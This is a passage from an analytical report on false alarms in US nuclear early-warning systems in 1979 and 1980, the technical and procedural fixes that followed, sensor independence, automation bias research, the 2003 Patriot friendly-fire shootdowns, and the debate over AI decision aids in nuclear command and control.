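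The main primary record is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, forwarded it with a covering note (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown reported that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A later posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives the number on the screens as 1,400, which may include land-based missiles.

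The Pentagon's war room called a threat assessment conference, the emergency call one level below the one that includes the president. Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, but without the president aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

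Officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed problems with the warning in less than a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had no tracks of the submarine missiles in the warning. Because some of this data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers, officers there could compare it with the false display. Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different moments in the same process.

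The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that the data came from a software test and reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain. It calls the press account, still common, that a staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. NORAD's own investigators spent four months on the question. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that they could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

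The underlying weakness was that NORAD was developing software on equipment that it could connect to the live system. Its officials had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but were refused for lack of money, according to the National Security Archive. Afterwards, NORAD banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. It also built a $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain. The centre opened in September 1980.

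Test data entered the live warning system twice in March 1980. On 5 March, a computer at a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast, which was not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real, and NORAD received the result. The next day, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia allowed test data to be sent out as real. Neither error caused an alert, because the people involved knew that tests were under way. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a general was monitoring each test, and for the 6 March test everyone concerned had received 72 hours' notice and was connected by telephone.

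### The chip that wrote twos, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines by sending routine messages in the same format as a real attack warning, normally with zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled these messages. In 1980, a chip inside it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so each command post could receive a different number in a different space.

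The common binary codes for 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one faulty bit could turn a count of zero missiles into 2, 200 or 2,020, depending on which digits it affected.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no false data. Its officers had no display of what their computers were sending out, so they could not see the problem themselves. The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. NORAD began a technical investigation.

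At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes of the first display SAC ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Its duty officer had standing instructions to do this at any indication of an attack, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape.

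The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles about six minutes after the first display. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. It later showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the confusion and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling it set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The president's command aircraft taxied into position in Washington but stayed on the ground. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

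This alarm may also be the source of a famous story about the 1979 alarm. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979, but the hour and the numbers are closer to those of 3 June 1980, and a note by Odom shows that he listened to the conference that night. Gates, or Brzezinski in telling him the story, may have merged the two events.

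After 3 June, NORAD added a software check to catch the fault and ran its computers in the same arrangement to see whether the fault would return. It returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the new check failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon did not call a threat assessment conference, and the president's command aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

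In both cases, the officers decided within minutes that the data was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues depended on luck. If a fault had produced a believable attack and sent the same numbers to every post, the only clue would have been that the sensors had detected nothing.

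### What NORAD changed

Investigators traced the fault to a type of chip that cost 46 cents. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause. The chip did not fail again in tests, so it is not certain that it caused the fault, but the pattern of errors makes that a reasonable conclusion.

GAO put more weight on the lack of checks on outgoing messages. Any chip can fail, and a well-designed system should detect when a message has changed between the computer that wrote it and the officer who reads it. NORAD added two standard tests for this. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which reveals any single wrong bit. For a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the whole message as a large number, divides it by a fixed value and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders.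 A 16-bit check misses about one in 65,000 random errors.

Where in the system the check is calculated matters as much as how good the check is. If the multiplexer had calculated the remainder after inserting the twos, the false message would have passed. The computer that first writes the message has to attach the check, and the final receiver has to test it, so that the check covers every component in between.

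NORAD also stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings. The new routine messages reported only the state of the connection and had no field for the number of missiles. A display at NORAD showed outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded if they included an attack warning. The commander of NORAD had to approve every warning before it was sent. NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software.

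SAC's instructions also changed, so that under most conditions its duty officer had to compare NORAD's message with the direct data from the sensors before alerting the crews. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), also records a new condition tied to NORAD's confidence in its system. The new instructions were perhaps the most important change, because they dealt with false messages from any cause, but following them used up some of the few minutes that the bombers had to get away.

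After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system was fundamentally sound because people had corrected the error before it could spread dangerously. In June 1980 he wrote that the new alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", though he remained sure that no irreversible action would follow from false data. The senators agreed that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO testified five years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible if "reactions" means steps short of a launch.

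Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that the human safeguards were as strong as Brown believed. The alarms occurred on ordinary days, when officers had good reason to expect a mistake. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, they might have been readier to launch the bombers. Sagan also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid harder questions about the system's design and the organisation that ran it. The refusal to pay for a test computer before 1979 supports this argument.

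One side's response to a false alarm can also become a warning sign for the other. When SAC's screen showed missiles that did not exist, crews started their engines, and Soviet intelligence might have noticed. Reporters asked in 1980 whether a Soviet response to an American alert could set off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official said only that he hoped the Soviet system had equally good safeguards.

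GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its 1985 testimony, notes that false reports continued after the repairs and that the system still contained incompatible computers. The central command post had also not yet received a power supply that would keep its computers running if power was interrupted.

### What a second kind of sensor is worth

In 1979 and 1980, officers trusted sensors that had detected no attack over screens that showed one. Dual phenomenology, the requirement that infrared and radar sensors both confirm an attack, formalizes the same idea. Hart and Goldwater describe it as a long-standing, fundamental feature of the American system. Its value can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an alarm is real from how often attacks happen and how often the sensors are right and wrong.

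All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that real attacks come once in 1,000 years, that a sensor detects 99% of them, and that it raises a serious false alarm once in 10 years. It then produces 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true alarms a year and 0.1 false ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is the share of true alarms in the total:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) = 0.0098, or about 1%.

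Attacks are so much rarer than the sensor's errors that about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the sensor is very good at detecting attacks.

Suppose a second sensor also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Both sensors then detect 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.00098 attacks a year, and both give a false alarm 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year. A confirmed alarm is therefore real with probability 0.00098 ÷ 0.00108, or about 91%.

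That result assumes that the sensors rarely make the same mistake. The table shows what happens as they do so more often.

| How often the second sensor agrees with a false alarm | False confirmed alarms | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | once in 10,000 years | 91% |
| About 1 in 90 | once in 900 years | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | once in 100 years | 9% |
| Always | once in 10 years | 1% |

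The row for 1 in 90 represents a system in which one false alarm in 100 has a cause that sets off both sensors, while the rest are independent as before. With that overlap, a confirmed alarm has a 47% chance of being real. Eliminating the second sensor's independent mistakes would raise that chance only to 49%, because the shared cause would still produce a false confirmed alarm once in 1,000 years. To raise it further, engineers have to find and remove the shared cause.

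The same arithmetic explains why the lack of detections was such strong evidence against an attack in 1979. If one sensor raises an alarm and a second, independent sensor detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers can draw this conclusion only if they know that the second sensor is working and that the missiles should already be in its view. In 1961 SAC did not know whether the radars were working. On Blair's timetable, a lack of radar detections means little before minute ten of an intercontinental attack.

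Requiring agreement doubles the share of attacks missed in this example, from 1% to 2%. An attacker who could blind one type of sensor would also prevent confirmation, so officers have reason to treat the rule as a guide to confidence rather than an absolute requirement.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack is in the first place. If officers believed during a crisis that the risk had risen to one attack in 10 years, an alarm from a single sensor would be about 50% likely to be real by the same calculation, even though the equipment would be no more reliable than before. This makes false alarms more persuasive in a crisis, when a mistake would also be most dangerous.

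Two sensors of the same kind provide weaker confirmation than two of different kinds, because they can make the same mistake for the same reason, though one can still reveal an error in the other. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the west coast had reported "with high confidence" on 3 October 1979 that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted impact was in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually tracked an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Its high confidence applied only to its own measurements and could not reflect the fact that other sensors had not detected a missile.

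### What makes separate sensors wrong together

The same physical conditions rarely cause false readings in both infrared and radar sensors. The sunlit clouds that caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, for example, would not have appeared on radar. The danger comes mostly from faults in the shared systems that send and combine the sensors' measurements.

Communication links are the clearest example of a shared point of failure, as the 1961 incident showed. If two sensors report through the same relay station, a fault there can cut off data from both. If they share a multiplexer, a fault in it can make both appear to have detected missiles. A shared power supply creates a similar risk. GAO warned repeatedly that the computers in Cheyenne Mountain had no uninterruptible power supply, so a single power failure could affect the processing of data from every sensor.

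Sensors that use different physics can lose their independence if the same software processes their data. If one program interprets both infrared and radar data, an error in its clock or map could shift both reports in the same direction and make them appear to agree. A backup computer running the same program would repeat the error. NORAD's temporary switch to different hardware and software in 1980 protected against this, although different programs can still contain the same mistake if their programmers worked from the same faulty specification.

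A shared database can link satellite and radar software in a less visible way. If both relied on one file of missile types, a wrong entry could make a research rocket look like a weapon to each of them. Radar software also needs to know which objects in orbit it can ignore. NORAD kept a catalogue of these objects, but GAO found that computer limitations had forced it to use less accurate calculations for most of the objects it tracked.

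Exercise data is particularly dangerous because it is designed to be believable. The twos that appeared in the missile counts in 1980 were easy to dismiss because they were random, but a good exercise includes matching satellite and radar reports in the right order. In 1979 the simulated attack affected NORAD's display but not the direct sensor feeds. If it had also replaced those feeds, officers at SAC would have lost their best evidence that the attack was false.

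A natural event can also disrupt several sensors at once, as a solar storm did to the early warning radars in May 1967. According to National Geographic, officers at SAC had to decide whether the interference was natural or a cover for an attack. CBS News reports that space-weather officers at NORAD were still trying to persuade commanders that the sun was responsible while SAC prepared more aircraft for launch. The explanation from people watching the sun helped in a way that more radars of the same kind would not have.

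People can also link independent sensors by letting one sensor's report influence how they interpret the other's data. An officer who has just heard that the satellites have detected an attack may take a faint radar echo as confirmation, even if they would have dismissed the same echo an hour earlier. On 3 June 1980, while the conference was trying to establish what was happening, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. The public record does not explain why, and expectation is only one possible explanation. One safeguard is to have the radar crew record their assessment before they hear anyone else's, though this takes time.

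Machine learning could make a warning system depend too heavily on one source in a way that is harder to notice. Saltini and colleagues expect warning systems to use artificial intelligence to combine sensor data, with the aim of reducing false alarms and confirming threats faster. A learned fusion model might well do this, since it could find relationships between sensors that programmers had missed. But it learns how much weight to give each source from its training examples. If the satellite report was correct in nearly every example, the model could score well by relying on that report and largely ignoring the radar.

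Such a model would work well until the satellite gave a false alarm. It would then report an attack with high confidence even though the radar showed nothing, and officers might think that both sensors had detected one. In the example above, they would believe that the alarm was 91% likely to be real when the true probability was close to 1%. There is no public record of this happening in a nuclear warning system. Showing officers each sensor's data alongside the combined result would at least let them see the disagreement, as the separate displays did in 1980.

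### Deliberate corruption

None of these faults was caused by an enemy. An intruder trying to cause a false alarm would try to make the false data plausible and consistent across sensors and command posts, to avoid the clues that exposed the accidents. A successful deception moves the system towards the bottom row of the table, where the second sensor always agrees with the first, so its confirmation adds no information.

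Hays warns that replacing analogue parts of the American system with digital ones improves speed and resilience but also creates new weaknesses to attack through computer networks and the radio spectrum. The error checks that NORAD added in 1980 offer little protection against such attacks. They detect accidental changes, but anyone who can alter a message can also recalculate an ordinary check to match. Cryptographic authentication is much harder to forge because it requires a secret key. However, it only proves which machine sent a message, and a compromised sensor or computer can send a false report with a valid key. Independent routes and equipment are therefore still necessary.

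An intruder might also want officers to dismiss a real attack. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers for recognising the false data in June, but noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts afterwards, while people searched for the source of the data. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray or erroneous data had come first.

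## From alert to decision: conferences, decision software and the people who use them

An alert from the warning system starts a telephone conference. Officers at several command posts compare their screens, and the commander of NORAD judges whether North America is under threat. If the threat looks real, more senior people join, eventually including the president. Software supplies most of the information they discuss, so the conference protects against a false alarm only if the people on it know when to doubt that information.

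### Three levels of conference

Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference in 1980. The lowest, a missile display conference, connects duty officers at the four main command posts. NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites and then tells everyone on the call whether a launch threatens North America, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, the next level is a threat assessment conference. The highest level is a missile attack conference.

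| Conference | Who joins | What it sets in motion | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Normally nothing outside the command posts | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to protect the forces, such as readying airborne command posts | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | A decision on whether and how to respond | 0 |

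Officers held about seven display conferences a day. Most followed harmless heat sources or routine changes to the sensors, and only 147 concerned a possible threat to the continent. Of the four threat assessment conferences, two followed the computer alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, and one followed a false radar warning caused by an old rocket body. Only the fourth involved real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired during training near the Kuril Islands in March 1980.

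Early in a missile's flight, software can only mark out the area where it might land, called the threat fan. In the Kuril case, one fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House memorandum from March 1980. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., before the conference began at 9:32. The president's command aircraft started to roll that same minute. After five minutes, officers established that the missiles were coming down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, and ended the conference. No equipment had failed, but the officers had needed a few more minutes of tracking.

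*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a more recent source, a partly censored Strategic Command instruction from 2011. The instruction mentions "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, which appear to be successors to the older levels. Nobody has published recent counts of these conferences. According to one account that Hayes cites, the satellite control base in Colorado now detects between six and 20 missile launches in an uneventful shift, and can detect hundreds in a day of war in the Middle East or Ukraine.

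### The script for a conference

Written rules govern much of what happens on these calls. Under a White House notification table from February 1977, a threat assessment conference became a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD assessed the threat as medium or high. The president joined when the most senior person on the call asked for him. Nobody had to approve the president's connection for a missile attack, but for some other emergency calls, such as those about hostile aircraft, the national security adviser or a deputy had to approve it unless one of them or the Pentagon's leaders had requested it.

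Blair's 2019 account leaves less room for discretion, since medium or high confidence is itself the reason to notify the president. The Pentagon's war room may first seek the defence secretary's approval, but it can go straight to the president if the secretary is unavailable, and Strategic Command can start the call instead. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and ten other advisers and commanders join if they get on the line in time, which Blair says some have failed to do in exercises and in real events. Those who connect only listen unless the president asks for their views, so the president might get a second opinion from only one or two people.

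Scripts also govern how crews report missiles fired at American forces and allies abroad. Hayes describes an operator announcing a launch report, repeating the announcement, and then giving the number of launches and the nearest country. The operator polls each listening post in turn and says "Nothing Heard" if one is silent. A central warning team then summarises the event, including the worst case and any information it knows to be false. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a warning message, to prevent accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one action.

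A script like this resembles rule-based software with people as its components. It gives fast, consistent results in the cases its writers foresaw and can go wrong in others. For example, the calling of a conference was enough to trigger the Pacific Command's needless take-off in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists essential under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. They asked whether training gave officers enough practice at departing from the list. Leaders needed practice too. According to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Joint Chiefs set up a top-secret series of exercises, Ivory Item, to let them rehearse responding to a surprise attack.

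### What software does and what people do

Saltini and colleagues give the fullest public list of what software does at this stage, although they inferred parts of it from open documents because the systems are secret. Computers predict each missile's path and point of impact and calculate the time remaining. Analytical tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine. Other programs monitor the readiness of American forces, so nobody has to telephone each unit, and display response options with their likely consequences. Planners can also test "what if" cases on simulators.

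Software for updating war plans is changing more than other decision software. Older programs calculated trajectories and launch schedules from fixed flight profiles and supply arrangements. The Pentagon now wants planners to revise targets and options as new intelligence arrives, which it calls adaptive planning. Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to generate and rank alternative strikes continuously, but they don't describe this as already in service.

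People still judge how far to trust the warning, recommend a response and choose one. Software can calculate where a missile will land much more reliably than anyone can establish why a country fired it. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that establishing why depends on political and military context that an artificial intelligence system may lack. Stanislav Petrov drew on that kind of context in 1983.

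The division of labour is less clear in practice. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed warns crews to classify each missile correctly because the classification prompts actions further up the chain. An officer who accepts the software's label therefore makes part of the later decision. Cortino and Murphy likewise expect monitoring, planning and decision-making to overlap in a crisis, as people struggle with time pressure and conflicting reports.

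### How people go wrong with automation

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, takes two forms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In missile warning, an error of commission would be accepting a false alarm as real, and an error of omission would be overlooking a real attack that the software had missed.

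More reliable software can make the bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely catch a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. A warning program that falsely reported an attack once in 20 years could therefore be more dangerous on that day than one that made small, visible errors every week.

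The opposite error is to reject a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Officers have good reasons to distrust missile warnings. All 147 possible threats that they assessed in those 18 months turned out not to be attacks. The doubt they learn from this is justified almost every day, but it would be most dangerous on the day of an attack. The Pentagon was sensible to respond more calmly to the second false alarm of June 1980, but it would have treated warnings of a real attack that afternoon with the same suspicion.

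Automation can also erode the skills people need when it fails. Under the 2011 instruction, crews pass warnings by voice in set formats if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain go down. Hayes thinks staff known as "walkers" may then carry information between consoles and reconcile it. Both fallbacks depend on people who can build a picture of an attack without the software that normally does it. Crews can practise this in exercises, but no public study measures how well they keep the skill.

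Confusion about which mode a system is in can also cause errors, as when a misplaced switch let test data through in March 1980. The rule on releasing warnings makes a similar mistake possible. An operator used to taking two actions to send a message could send one by accident after the commander had reduced the requirement to a single action. The commander would make that change in a crisis, when a false message could do the most harm.

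Finally, approval can become a formality. On Blair's timetable, warning teams have three minutes from the first satellite detection to report, which leaves little time to do more than confirm that the equipment is working. But if an organisation settles in advance how much error it will tolerate, the person who approves each case has little left to decide, however much time there is. Kahn and colleagues think Israel's use in Gaza of a targeting program called Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. They consider early press reports that officers had seconds to approve its targets probably wrong.

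### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for automation bias. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that two of the researchers had run in 2022.

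Each participant judged from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. They answered, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

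| Result | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

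The third row is the most useful because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The second row also includes rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could make the error of following wrong advice in those. In the third row, the cadets' odds of making that error were about 60% lower than the public's.

The last row is probably weak evidence of distrust, because Kahn and colleagues seem to have included rounds in which the advice merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of them, about 519 easier rounds should have included advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. If agreeing rounds were included, a cadet who was right and stayed right would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot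 separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

They suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' advantage, but concede that they cannot prove it. Their own statistics give little support to the AI part, because knowledge of AI did not predict errors once they had accounted for which group a person belonged to. Another difficulty is that the public scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

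Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sound only if the testing claims are accurate, and a decision aid with an inflated test record might mislead cadets more than it would mislead civilians.

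These findings only partly match earlier ones. In the full survey of 9,000 adults, people did switch more often when the adviser seemed well tested, and bias followed a curve in which people who knew a little about AI could be more biased than those who knew a lot. The cadets may simply know more about AI than the adults surveyed. The review by Lyell and Coiera concerned aids that people had learned to rely on because the aids kept being right. The cadets had no chance to develop such reliance in ten rounds with advice that was wrong half the time.

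The experiment also differs from missile warning in ways that probably make the bias look smaller. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, while a warning officer usually sees the software's classification first. Nobody could make an error of omission. The cadets were about 23, faced no danger and worked alone. A conference puts several people on the problem. If three people judged independently and each had an 8.3% chance of accepting the same false report, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 cases. On a real call they hear one another, and the second and third may follow the first.

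### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, and both crew members died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot, Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, as The Register (2004) reported.

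Patriot's software classifies an object by features such as its speed, height and angle of descent. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the British inquiry found that the software's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado was descending rapidly towards its base. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the software made this error even though the Tornado was flying as one of a pair.

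The battery's crew checked the target by sending an "identification friend or foe" signal, a coded radio challenge to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. No reply came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power, though it seemed to the aircrew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy missile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either. The target met the software's criteria and appeared to be a missile coming straight at the battery, so its crew fired in self-defence. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that they had followed their rules of engagement.

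The operators had less than a minute to decide, according to an American military report that FlightGlobal describes. They were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before. The Cove gives three minutes between the software's classification and the aircraft's destruction, but it may be measuring from an earlier point.

The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean that it was working apart from the wider air-defence network, for reasons to do with its communications equipment. The crew, not the computer, launched the missile, and they did so without information from anyone else about the same airspace.

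Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the inquiry's eight contributory factors, which include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the routing of aircraft. Only one was a fault in the Tornado's equipment. This makes the case a poor example of automation bias in the narrow sense of one person trusting a machine too much. The crew followed a procedure that gave the software's label too much weight. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction and attribute errors of this sort to senior commanders rather than the operators.

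The F/A-18 case is the better example of mode confusion. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes a crew that saw a ballistic missile on its screen that did not exist. The crew brought its launchers to "ready" while the system was set to fire automatically, and the system launched without anyone intending it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005 and judged that the way the system operated was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. Operators had learned to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war involved only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software misclassified just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the same period as the nine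 real engagements.

The same imbalance is more extreme in nuclear warning, where there have been thousands of harmless events and no attacks. Nuclear warning also depends on criteria that people write in advance with the worst case in mind, and on officers who see a label before the evidence for it. Strategic Air Command found in 1961 that a missing signal is just as hard to interpret.

Other features make a nuclear mistake less likely. A Patriot crew could fire on the basis of one radar and one unanswered challenge, whereas in American nuclear warning several command posts compare data from different kinds of sensor, and only the president can order a launch. The 2011 instruction also allows more false reports of short-range missiles in exchange for speed, which it calls "assured" warning, but requires warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous. Hayes doubts that real data can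 meet that standard, and points out that both kinds of warning use the same satellites and ground stations, so an error can pass from one to the other.

Nuclear crews are worse off than Patriot operators in one respect, because they have never seen the attack they watch for and can practise recognising it only in exercises based on scenarios someone else imagined. Patriot operators fought real missiles, and investigators could learn from the wreckage their mistakes left.

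### Do decision aids give leaders more time?

General Cotton, the former head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), made the best-known case for more capable software. He said that artificial intelligence could give leaders more "decision space" as long as a person stayed in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Breaking Defense quotes him as seeking "faster and better decisions", with centralised data as the first step. In 2024 STRATCOM was already developing "human-led" decision tools that use AI. Critics accept that such tools might be faster but worry that they would hide uncertainty and narrow the choices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* takes a middle position, arguing that better detection could strengthen deterrence, but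 only if the government manages hazards such as automation bias and invented outputs.

The claim that AI would save time is weakest for a surprise attack. In Warrior Maven's paraphrase of Cotton, AI could help provide the president with options in minutes instead of hours, but a president who has just learned of incoming missiles doesn't have hours to begin with. On Blair's timetable, the briefing on threat and options takes about one minute, so faster software could save at most that minute. Reaching the president and the advisers takes five minutes. Cutting that to two would extend the deliberation from seven minutes to ten, but this might require better telephones and more practice rather than AI. A submarine-launched missile would leave about a minute for all these steps, so faster software would barely help.

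The claim is more plausible for a crisis that builds over days. Planners would need to revise options as forces moved and intelligence changed, and software could cut hours of that work to minutes. A president might see options suited to the actual situation before any missile was launched. That would be a real gain, although nobody outside the government can measure it.

Commanders also have to use the time that software saves to deliberate, rather than to make more decisions or act sooner. In its 2026 war against Iran, the American military used a program called Maven, which reportedly got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues note that such software was central to the military's ability to strike thousands of targets in a short period. Much of the saved time therefore went into making more decisions. A nuclear launch is a single decision, so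 the parallel is loose, but a head of Strategic Command who could get a recommendation sooner might also come under pressure to act on it sooner.

Supporters and critics each have some evidence on clarity. Seven display conferences a day would overwhelm people who had to interpret raw signals, and Agahi suggests that AI could spot the unusual readings of a failing sensor, which would have been valuable in several past alarms. But a clear display can be inaccurate. The Patriot crew saw an unmistakable symbol for a missile, with no indication of how broad the criteria behind it were. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best protection against automation bias was to make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Simple explanations from the machine could increase misplaced trust. A useful aid would therefore show what else might have produced the same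 reading and ask for the officer's own assessment before revealing its classification.

The worry about narrowed choices is the hardest to test, because the real displays are secret. Some narrowing happens without software, since a president who hears several options and one recommendation within a minute has little time to ask for alternatives. Adaptive planning might increase the number of options, but someone still has to choose which few to present, and software that ranks them would influence that choice. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* adds that many courses of action work only within a limited time. A screen that counted down to the loss of each option would be accurate, but it would also push a president towards launching. Listing delay as an option, with an estimate of which forces would survive, would make the consequences of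 waiting as visible as the deadline.

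## Automation in the response: launch orders, missile control and automatic retaliation

Machines could in principle carry out every step after a president chooses an option, but people and locks interrupt the sequence at several points to prevent an unauthorized launch.

### From a decision to a launch order

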